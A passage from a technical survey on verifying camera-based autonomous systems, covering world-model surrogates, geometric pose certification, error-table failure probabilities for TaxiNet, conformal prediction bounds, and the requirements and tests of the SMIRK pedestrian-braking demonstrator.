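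In another experiment, the lane marker had a gap of varying width. Serrano and colleagues did not label the gap, but the decoder had an extra input, which it learned to use for the width. With a looser error bound of 0.5 metres, the solver proved the bound in 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

### World models in the closed loop

These proofs concern single images. For a closed-loop proof, the verifier starts from a set of states and bounds the images the surrogate can generate for them, then the actions the controller can take, then the next states. It repeats this at every step. Each bound is somewhat too wide, and the excess accumulates.

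Early surrogates for this purpose were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN learns to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and a few random numbers in its input let it produce different images for the same state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two examples. Katz and colleagues used a GAN in 2022 for an aircraft that taxis by camera, with images of 8 by 16 pixels. Cai, Fan and Bak used one in 2025 for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, with images of 32 by 32 pixels.

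In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the excess to the random numbers. These have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of them corresponds to real conditions, and a wide range produces images that no camera would record. Their deterministic world model, first described in December 2025, takes no random input and generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image for each state.

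The training gives more weight to the pixels that affect the controller. To find them, Geng and colleagues cover one patch of an image at a time and measure how much the controller's action changes. The training also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the drawn and original images. This makes sense because the images influence the car only through the controller, but it ties the surrogate to one controller. When the penalty had a very large weight, the drawings became much worse while the actions hardly changed, so the surrogate was imitating the controller's responses more than the camera.

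Geng and colleagues tested the model on a braking car in CARLA and on three standard exercises: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and controlling a pendulum. For each set of starting states, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin by which the system meets its requirement over 20 steps. The gap between these bounds was narrower than with a GAN in every test, by a factor ranging from 1.9 for the hill to 69 for the pole. Computing the bounds for one set took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the GAN.

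Covering a whole region of starting states takes thousands of these computations. In 800 seconds, the method determined whether the requirement was met for 92% of the pole's region. For the car, which started 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle with brakes of uncertain strength, it did so for 44%. Most of the remaining excess came from the surrogate and the controller network, not from the equations of motion.

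The bounds are narrower, but if each distance has only one image, the proof does not cover variation in light, weather or clothing. Geng and colleagues expect the model to work poorly under large changes in lighting.

Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation but give each extra input a physical meaning. In their version of the braking study, this input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The state determines the geometry of the picture, and the sun's height adjusts the brightness of each colour. A proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can identify, much like part of an operational design domain. It holds even if the sun jumps to a new height at every step.

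The study divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as proved if the car stops in time from every state in it. It counts as refuted if a simulated run using the surrogate's images ends in a collision from at least one state in the cell.

| Surrogate | Verification by | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
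| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row, and Akinwande and colleagues expect the full grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The refuted cells reveal little about perception. They make up about 35% of the grid, and no controller could stop the car in time if it started in about 32% of the grid, because the car in this model can decelerate at 7.93 m/s² at most.

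The only complete result in the table is for the grey GAN, the less faithful of the two surrogates. Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate's images with the simulator's using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. The grey GAN scored 0.449 and the colour world model scored 0.823. The GAN reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost most of its structure.

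More accurate perception networks are also harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells for a small network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger network with an average error of 0.17 metres.

### Drawing a known shape by geometry

For a flat object of known dimensions, no training is necessary, because the laws of perspective determine where each corner appears in the image. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, describe the object as a set of polygons. The camera's pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. For a corner at position $v$ on the object, they compute

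$$\lambda = K\,(R\,v + T).$$

The matrix $R$ and the vector $T$ give the camera's orientation and position, and $K$ contains its focal length and image centre. Dividing the first two components of $\lambda$ by the third gives the corner's pixel coordinates. For example, with a focal length of 250 pixels, a point 100 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears $250 \times 2/100 = 5$ pixels right of the centre.

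A pixel is white if it lies inside one of the projected polygons. To test this, Santa Cruz and colleagues compute one number per edge, whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which happens exactly when

$$\sum_i |a_i| = \Bigl|\sum_i a_i\Bigr|.$$

A neural network encodes the camera model's operations so that verification tools can process them. Its parameters come from the camera's specifications and the object's dimensions.

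This model then serves to train a second network, which estimates the pose from the image, and to bound its error. Santa Cruz and colleagues draw the object from a grid of poses and record the estimator's largest error on the grid, $\varepsilon$. Suppose the true pose is at most $\eta$ from the nearest grid pose. The estimate can then be wrong by $\varepsilon$ at the grid pose, by a further $\eta$ because the true pose is a different one, and by the amount the estimate changes between the two. If $L_{\hat c}$ and $L_N$ limit how fast the image changes with the pose and the estimate with the image, that last amount is at most $L_{\hat c} L_N\,\eta$. Poses less than a small distance $\delta$ apart may also give the same image, since pixels have a finite size. The certified bound is

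$$\text{error} \;\le\; (\eta + \delta)(L_{\hat c} L_N + 1) + \varepsilon.$$

With $\eta = \delta = 0.01$, $L_{\hat c} L_N = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it comes to 0.17.

Robust safety filters need such a bound on the perception error. Here the bound follows from a camera model, whereas Dean and colleagues had to estimate the slope of the error from samples. The computation grows quickly as the grid gets finer, since 20 values for each of the six pose numbers already make 64 million images.

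The bound holds only if the whole object is in view and the real image differs from the calculated one in at most a set number of pixels. Poses that give the same image must also lie within $\delta$ of each other. The outline of an octagonal sign looks the same after an eighth of a turn, so the guarantee has to exclude some of the sign's orientations.

### From one image to a set of possible poses

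*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses the same geometry, without a perception network, to calculate which poses could have produced a given image. For a simple example, suppose only the camera's distance from a white stripe is unknown. The camera has a focal length of 250 pixels and faces the centre of the stripe, which is 20 metres wide. The stripe's right edge is 10 metres from its centre, so from a distance of $d$ metres the edge appears $2500/d$ pixels to the right of the image centre.

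1. Before the flight, the program divides the possible poses into boxes. Let one box contain the distances from 100 to 125 metres and another those from 125 to 150.
2. For each box, it calculates every place where the edge could appear. This is 20 to 25 pixels from the centre for the nearer box and 16.7 to 20 for the farther one. It then marks all pixels that the stripe could cover from any pose in the box.
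3. When an image arrives, the program discards every box whose marked area fails to cover all the white pixels. If the last white pixel extends from 22 to 23, the farther box drops out.
4. In each remaining box, it finds the white pixels that could contain the edge. The white area ends at the edge of the stripe, so here the edge must lie between 22 and 23.
5. It converts these limits back into limits on the pose. The distance is between $2500/23 = 108.7$ and $2500/22 = 113.6$ metres.

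In the full method, every corner of every marking limits all six pose numbers, and the true pose has to satisfy all these limits. The relation between pose and pixel position is nonlinear, so the program uses a linear approximation and widens each limit by the largest possible approximation error. Ladner and colleagues prove that, if the camera model is right, the resulting set always contains the true pose.

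The landing test used 100 random poses from a region that covers a landing manoeuvre, with a generated image of 200 by 200 pixels for each. It was repeated with three runway markings: the number 30, the letter R and a group of stripes. The computed set contained the true pose every time. The images came from the same camera model that the method assumes, so this result confirms the mathematics and the code but provides no evidence about real cameras.

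The sets made up 0.16% to 0.64% of the region's volume on average, depending on the marking. Because the region has six dimensions, a set with 0.16% of the volume that was equally narrow in all six would still span about a third of each range. The sets were much tighter than average close to the runway. Each image took 2 to 3 seconds to process on a laptop-class processor, and an airliner on approach covers roughly 150 to 200 metres in that time. Ladner and colleagues expect faster code to shorten the processing time.

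Another test used 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, taken with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness and so picks out edges well. A motion-capture system supplied the true poses. The method allowed up to 1% of the pixels to be wrong, and the computed set again contained the true pose for every image. The set made up 5.5% of the region for raw images and 1.2% after simple noise removal.

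The method also assumes that noise never switches off a pixel on the object's edge. In the example with the stripe, suppose the true distance is 111 metres. If noise switched off the pixel from 22 to 23, the program would place the edge between 21 and 22 and report a distance between 113.6 and 119.0 metres. The supposedly certified set would not contain the true distance.

### The distance between surrogate and camera

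A proof about a surrogate also holds for the real system if, for every state $x$ and every environment $e$ in which the machine has to work, some surrogate image $\hat c(x,z)$ matches the camera's image $c(x,e)$ to within a tolerance the proof allows. This kind of image conformance is more demanding than conformance to a perception contract, which compares only a few numbers per image. The papers support this condition with quite different evidence.

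| Work | Compared with | Distance from the camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Girard-Satabin and colleagues | Nothing | No measure; they ask for realistic and varied images |
| Serrano and colleagues | Simulator images used in training | Structural similarity 0.823 |
| Geng and colleagues | Simulator images | Average difference in action 0.013 to 0.025; in trajectory 0.07% to 4.45% of the state range |
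| Akinwande and colleagues (colour model) | New simulator images | Typical pixel error 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1; structural similarity 0.823 |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Event-camera images of a traffic sign | Assumed limit on the number of wrong pixels |
| Ladner and colleagues | 138 event-camera images | Limit of 1% wrong pixels, chosen empirically |

(The two scores of 0.823 agree by coincidence.)

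All the trained surrogates in the table imitate a simulator, so a proof would have to account for two differences, one between the surrogate and the simulator and one between the simulator and a physical camera. The measurements cover only the first, and they are averages, whereas a proof needs a limit on the difference that holds for every image. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

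A verifier could try to account for the difference by checking the network on all images near each surrogate image, as in a proof of local robustness, but the neighbourhood would have to be so large that the bounds would become very loose. The colour model's typical pixel error is about twelve times the radius of 0.01 in the earlier robustness example.

Geng and colleagues relax the requirement by comparing actions instead of images, which is sensible because two different images often lead to the same action. They measured the difference in trajectories from 20 starting states per system, and they plan to bound this difference statistically in future work.

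The geometric methods include the difference in the theorem as a limit on wrong pixels, which engineers can check against recorded images with known poses. The program can sometimes detect a violation in operation, whereas a trained network would still return an estimate. If step 3 discards every box, no pose in the region is consistent with the image, so some assumption must be false.

However, the number of wrong pixels is a crude measure. One per cent of the event camera's image is 3,072 pixels, and a distant sign 50 pixels across covers fewer than that, so noise within the limit could hide the whole sign. Only the separate assumption about edges rules this out.

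### What a pedestrian would require

A geometric model suits runways because their markings are flat and standardised, and the crew knows which runway to expect. Six numbers then determine the ideal black-and-white image, which omits colour and texture. The model represents snow and worn paint as wrong pixels. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that weather can make the markings invisible, in which case their guarantee does not apply.

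A geometric model of a pedestrian would need joint angles, body proportions, clothing and luggage in addition to the six pose numbers. If this takes only 20 more numbers and the program splits the range of each into two intervals, the number of boxes grows by a factor of about a million. Even then, the model would omit anyone whose outline it cannot produce, such as a person in a wheelchair or under a large umbrella.

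A generative network could learn to draw pedestrians from photographs, as the world models learned to draw a road. The proof would then cover only the pedestrians that the network can draw. If the training photographs showed no one in a wheelchair, the verifier could report success without checking the detector on anyone in a wheelchair, and no counterexample would reveal the omission.

The geometric guarantees also assume that the object is in the image. The landing test involves locating the aircraft, and it samples only poses from which the marking is visible. The braking car must first determine whether there is a pedestrian on a street full of other shapes. Santa Cruz and colleagues extend their method to images with other objects in them, but their detector still detects only a single shape known in advance.

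On a closed site such as a warehouse, the operator could work around this problem by having workers wear a flat marker of known, fixed dimensions, much as slow vehicles carry the sign in Ladner and colleagues' test. The geometry would then apply to the marker, as long as it stays flat, clean and turned towards the camera. It would not protect a visitor without a marker.

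## Can measured error rates stand in for a specification?

Engineers can count how often the network's estimates are wrong even if nobody can describe the camera's images mathematically. They collect images whose true state they know, record the network's estimate for each one, and put the results in a table. A closed-loop analysis can then use the table in place of the camera and the network. The analysis gives a probability of failure rather than a proof that the system never fails.

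*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, the taxiing network mentioned earlier. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 metres from the centreline, which takes it off the taxiway, or points more than 35 degrees away from the line.

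### From an error table to a failure probability

To keep the model small, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the positions into five bands of 3.2 metres and the headings into three bands of about 23 degrees. On 11,108 images from Boeing, TaxiNet chose the correct position band for 62.39% and the correct heading band for 69.99%. The counts for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
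| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total turns counts into probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network reports "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. In general, if $C(x,\hat y)$ is the number of images with true state $x$ and estimate $\hat y$, the model uses

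$$P(\hat y \mid x) = \frac{C(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{y'} C(x,y')}.$$

The controller $g$ and the dynamics $f$ are known, so the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ in one cycle is the sum of $P(\hat y \mid x)$ over all estimates $\hat y$ for which $f(x, g(\hat y)) = x'$. This makes the closed loop a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all sequences of states that end in failure. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for 30 cycles.

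The first few cycles are easy to work out from the published tables and control rules. Take an aircraft on the centreline that points straight ahead. TaxiNet reports its position correctly with probability 0.842 and places it slightly to the right of the line with probability 0.148. The controller goes straight if both reports are correct. It also goes straight if the network reports "slightly right" and "pointing left", because such an aircraft would already be on its way back to the line. Together, these cases have probability

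$$0.842 \times 0.675 + 0.148 \times 0.304 = 0.61.$$

In the remaining 39% of cases, the controller turns an aircraft that was on course, usually to the right (27% of all cases). The aircraft is then one band to the right of the line and points right. The controller turns it right again with probability 3.7%, mostly because the network outputs "left" for an aircraft that points right, as it did for 211 images in the table. The second turn breaks the 35-degree limit, so the probability that the aircraft fails in this way within two cycles is about 1%. The probability that it leaves the taxiway within three cycles is 0.9%.

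These figures describe a very coarse model, in which a single turn changes the heading by a whole band, so they don't predict how often Boeing's aircraft would fail. But they show how the table connects perception errors to system failures, which an accuracy figure alone cannot do.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check. They used a program to search for patterns in the values of TaxiNet's late neurons that occur only when the estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 of 5,554 test images, and the network was wrong on all 755. If an image matches a selected pattern, the system discards the image and takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check, and accuracy on these was 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. With the tables for these images, both failure probabilities above fall to about 0.4%.

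### Errors that persist

The aircraft aborts if ten images in a row fail the check. The model treats each image as an independent draw that fails with probability 0.179, so the predicted chance of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability as a sign that the mechanism works well. But images taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same. If low sun causes the first failure, it will probably cause the next nine too, and the aircraft will abort far more often than the model predicts.

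The same assumption affects the main calculation, which draws a new error for each cycle from the row for the current state, as if the weather and light could change completely between images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* shows how much this matters by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones, making a table for each, and calculating the failure probability over two periods of 20 cycles. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

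| Light | Probability of failure in 40 cycles |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. It assumes that the light is sampled again for every image, which does not happen in any real taxi run.

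If nobody knows in advance when the light will change, a separate rule gives an upper limit. Suppose that the probability of failing in any one period is at most $\epsilon$, whether it is bright or dark, and that an aircraft which survives a period is in a condition where the same limit applies to the next. Then the probability of failing within $k$ periods is at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

For TaxiNet, the paper proves this with $\epsilon = 0.306$ in any mixture of bright and dark periods, so the limit reaches 84% after five periods. In bright light alone, this holds with $\epsilon = 0.01$ for suitable starting conditions, and the limit after five periods is 4.9%.

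Separate tables help only with conditions someone has thought to separate. For the braking car, suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images at every distance beyond 20 metres. The car covers the stretch from 40 metres to 20.25 metres in 13 cycles, and a controller with memory needs only one detection in that time. If the misses are independent, the chance of 13 in a row is $0.1^{13}$, or one in ten trillion. But if one pedestrian in ten wears a coat that the network never detects, and the network always detects everyone else, the chance is one in ten. Both detectors produce the same error table. To tell them apart, engineers would have to record which images belong to the same approach, or make the coat part of the state.

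### Intervals instead of single figures

An error table also contains chance variation, because it comes from a limited number of images. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left led to the report "right". At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from zero to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool that turns such uncertainty about the table into an interval for the failure probability. It could handle only a few cycles within two hours, and only after they had removed the transitions with no observations. Removing these made very little difference in the one comparison the tool could complete.

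Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build the confidence intervals into the perception model in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Their system is close to the running example. A car must brake for a stationary obstacle, and the network reports only whether it detects one. They divide the distances into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. With 90 detections in 100 images, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.95. For 95% confidence in 40 bins at once, each bin needs a wider 99.875% interval.

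That interval is for the average detection rate over the bin, and a car at the far end may be harder to detect than average. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection rate as a function of distance. If the curve rises by 0.04 across a bin, they extend the interval by 0.04 in both directions, which here gives 0.78 to 0.99. The model checker then searches for the detection rates within these intervals that make a collision most likely and least likely.

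They tested the method in CARLA with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota as the obstacle. The data for the model were 181,000 images from 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second. In a separate set of 500 drives, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second with the braking system active, and it crashed in 330 of them. The method's interval for the probability of safety was consistent with this result for every bin width they tried. An older method that used the measured rates without confidence intervals was wrong for every bin width.

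This is good evidence that single figures are unsafe. But the intervals can be very wide, especially with large bins, and the proof that they contain the true probability assumes that the real detection rate changes within a bin no more than the fitted curve does. The model's detection rate also depends only on the state. The intervals account for having too few images of the red Toyota, but they don't measure how the network would handle a pedestrian in a dark coat.

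### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an error bound instead of a table. Suppose engineers have recorded $N$ errors on images that played no part in training. They sort them from smallest to largest as $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(N)}$ and choose a permitted failure rate $\alpha$. The bound is

$$q = z_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error then satisfies

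$$P(z_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 recorded errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest of them. If the new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

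A robust safety filter could use this bound, but its guarantee covers a run only if every error stays within the bound. So far, the 95% applies to one new image. Suppose the bound holds with 99% probability at each of 100 steps. The only general way to combine these probabilities is the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. Here the sum is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, so there is no guarantee for the run.

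The probability that all 100 steps stay within the bound depends on how the errors are spread across runs. If the errors are independent, it is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the bad images all occur in the same few runs, it can be as high as 99%. If every run contains exactly one bad image, it is zero.

To guarantee 95% for the whole run by this route, each step may fail with a probability of only $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. The formula for $k$ then sets a minimum number of samples, because $k$ cannot exceed $N$:

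$$(N+1)(1-\alpha) \le N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.0005$, this is 1,999. Consecutive images from one drive are not exchangeable with an image from a new drive, so engineers need 1,999 separate drives. With exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, which is likely to be so large that the car could hardly move.

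A better approach treats the whole run as a single sample. Engineers take the largest error in each recorded run and apply the formula to these maxima. A 95% guarantee then needs at least 19 runs instead of 1,999. The method also doesn't assume that errors within a run are independent, because it never splits the run up. A missed pedestrian can count as an infinite error. With 99 recorded runs, the bound stays finite if at most four of them contain a miss. If five or more do, the bound is infinite and no 95% guarantee is possible.

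The drawback is that one bad stretch determines the bound for the entire run. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe earlier work that reduces this problem by giving each time step its own weight. They argue that errors often depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed whether the car reaches that speed after two seconds or after ten. They therefore divide the states into regions, each with its own bound, and use a search procedure modelled on evolution to find the division that gives the tightest results.

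The permitted failure rate can also differ between regions. For the braking car, an engineer could allow a 4% chance that some error beyond 40 metres exceeds its bound and a 1% chance for errors closer in. The total for the whole run is still 5%, since the union bound now adds up two regions instead of 100 steps. A verifier then computes all the states the system can reach if every error stays within the bound for its region. Many regions create many cases to follow, so Geng, Waite and colleagues merge similar cases to keep the computation manageable, although this makes the result somewhat looser.

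They applied the method to two systems. In the first, one network estimates an underpowered car's position on a hill from images, and another controls the car. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that locates itself with a laser scanner. The regions are defined by one state variable for the car on the hill and two for the racing car. In both systems, the computed reachable sets were significantly smaller than those computed with time-dependent bounds.

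However the bound is computed, the 95% is an average over all runs. If 3% of pedestrians wear dark coats and the network misses every one of them, the guarantee can still hold. Stricter guarantees also need far more data. Since $N$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$, a guarantee that fails in at most one approach in a million needs at least 999,999 recorded approaches to pedestrians, each with ground truth.

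### When deployment differs from calibration

Error tables and conformal bounds both assume that the machine will operate in the same mix of conditions in which engineers collected the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly state that their analysis requires the distribution of images to stay fixed and the test images to represent it.

Robust versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption by allowing a limited shift. In the simplest version, engineers assume that no event's probability differs by more than $\epsilon$ between calibration and deployment. The probability of an error outside the bound in deployment is then at most $\alpha + \epsilon$. To keep a 95% guarantee with $\epsilon = 0.03$, engineers calibrate for 98%. With 99 recorded runs, they use the 98th smallest maximum instead of the 95th, and the minimum number of runs rises from 19 to 49.

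This works only for small shifts. Suppose 2% of the calibration runs took place at dusk but 10% of deployment runs do, with no other change. Then $\epsilon$ can be as large as 0.08, and no finite bound reaches 95%. An engineer who knows both percentages can do better by giving each dusk run five times its normal weight and slightly reducing the weight of the others. Weighting does not help with conditions that are missing from the calibration data, such as the first snow of the year. In either version, someone has to supply the size or form of the shift, because the calibration data contain no information about it.

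Engineers can instead measure the shift by collecting new data where the machine will operate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, include this measurement in the guarantee. They build a model with intervals for the error rates, much like that of Cleaveland and colleagues, and use a model checker to compute the lowest probability of safety that the intervals allow. Then they collect estimates paired with ground truth in the new environment and compute the probability, given these data, that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The guarantee has two levels: "with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$". If the environment has changed, the confidence falls while the safety figure stays the same.

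An agent in a simulated task had to reach a target, but its estimates of the target's position were noisy. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% for the most distant start to 84% for the nearest. To test the second level, Peper and colleagues shifted the estimates by a constant amount in ten new environments. The agent's actual success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten. The confidence was between 65% and 78% in four environments without a shift.

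The method recognised large shifts reliably, but its performance on smaller shifts is harder to judge because Peper and colleagues left out environments with a shift between 0 and 2.45 units, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model. The reported confidences are also medians over all states, so up to half of the states may have lower ones. The theorem covers a stricter version that uses the confidence for the worst state, but that confidence tends to be very low wherever data are scarce.

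The safety figure depends strongly on how finely the model divides the states. When Peper and colleagues halved the side of each cell from 1 unit to 0.5, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 3.6% to 99.98%. They also verified the car on the hill, this time with noisy images, and obtained 99.91% for two starting states. In both, the car starts close to the top and moving fast, so it needs only three or four steps.

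All this requires ground truth from the new environment before the machine relies on the guarantee there, so it works better for an airport that an operator can survey in advance than for a road where fog may form during the drive.

### Checking estimates without ground truth

A machine in operation can check whether its estimates are consistent with other information, even though it cannot compare them with the true state. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies this kind of check to sequences of estimates. For a taxiing aircraft, it computes which sequences guarantee safety, given the controller and the dynamics, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the network's output departs from them. This monitor has to be stricter than one that has access to the true state, because it must reject any sequence that might lead to failure. The paper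 uses measured error rates to estimate how often the alarms would occur.

A single image can be enough to check an estimate of a landing aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). A network marks the four corners of the runway, which gives eight pixel coordinates. The pose consists of only six numbers, so two pieces of information are left over for checking. A program finds the pose that best fits the marked corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and rejects the estimate if the marked and calculated corners differ too much. Satellite navigation receivers use the same idea, called integrity monitoring, when they have more satellite signals than they need.

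The threshold depends on the usual accuracy of the corners. Suppose each coordinate is typically off by $\sigma$ pixels, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution. If $r_i$ is the disagreement in coordinate $i$, a healthy image exceeds the threshold $T$ with probability

$$P\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{8} r_i^2 > T\right) \approx e^{-T/2}.$$

A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of healthy images. At ten images a second, this would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds, so a practical system would have to use a higher threshold or tolerate occasional rejections.

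The check works best when one corner is badly wrong, for example because the network has mistaken a tyre mark for the edge of the runway. It fails when the corners are wrong together in a way that matches another pose. Small errors in the eight corner coordinates can vary in eight independent directions, and six of these look exactly like a change of pose. If all four corners move 5 pixels to the right in a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels, the result is nearly the same as if the aircraft had turned about one degree to the left. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the disagreement can be zero even though the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway.

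Other sensors reduce this blind spot. If gyroscopes supply the orientation, only three numbers remain unknown, leaving five pieces of information for checking instead of two. Even a rough satellite position would rule out the parallel runway.

The method depends on knowing the runway's dimensions in advance, so it does not carry over to pedestrians.

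## What requirements do engineers write for pedestrian and runway detectors?

Engineers have no formula for "this image shows a pedestrian", so they write requirements in ordinary language and attach testable numbers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete set of requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built as an open demonstrator. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

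SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects the detection if the object looks too different from the training images. If the detection also passes a few plausibility rules, the car brakes at full force.

### From one sentence to a list of numbers

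SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can violate this by missing a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or by braking for nothing, which the driver can't prevent. Borg and colleagues therefore split the requirement in two. The perception component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar gives less than four seconds to collision, and reject false positives that don't resemble the training data.

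Engineers then turn these sentences into numerical limits. The table lists four of these limits, with the results on 208,884 images that the developers had not used in training.

| Quantity | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct identifications within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
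| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second. It met both requirements easily. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and no image in the system tests took longer than 52 milliseconds.

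In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The full system therefore passed the test without meeting the requirement as written.

Some of the limits have a physical reason. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, just under the 80-metre range. The 93% threshold comes from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of crashes.

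### The construction worker

The anomaly detector brought false positives below the limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it raised misses from 210 to 2,972. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of one figure, a male construction worker.

The test images contained only three people: a businesswoman, a child and the worker. The networks had trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothes were presumably unfamiliar. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If each person appears in a third of the images at that range, the anomaly detector rejected about 8.3% of the worker's images, which exceeds the 7% limit. The system meets that limit only on average. Borg and colleagues show separately that SMIRK meets the limits for children, whom they consider the most difficult group, but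 they report no such check for the worker.

These errors also persist, because once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

One of SMIRK's robustness requirements, to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, conflicts with the purpose of the anomaly detector, which is to reject whatever looks unfamiliar. A pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes falls under both, and the text doesn't specify which takes priority.

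### Tests of the whole system

To test the complete SMIRK braking system, Borg and colleagues divided starting positions, speeds, angles and appearances into classes, which gave 2,430 combinations with a pedestrian. They selected 25 that together covered the possible pairs of classes, and ran another 13 scenarios with geometric shapes instead of people. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it started braking at the first image for which the time to collision was below four seconds.

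Two of the 25 still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at almost full speed. The test counts as passed because it only requires SMIRK to start braking. With the brakes of our running example, a car at that speed needs 21.3 metres to stop and would have hit even a stationary pedestrian, so this test began outside the invariant. Perception did not cause the collision, so a system can satisfy the requirement on every image and still hit someone.

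### Words that the simulator defines

Several words in SMIRK's requirements, most clearly "pedestrian", would need a definition on a real road. In the tests, a pedestrian is one of eight figures in the simulator's catalogue, and every other object is a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder. The requirement to identify people regardless of appearance is testable only because the catalogue limits appearance to eight possibilities.

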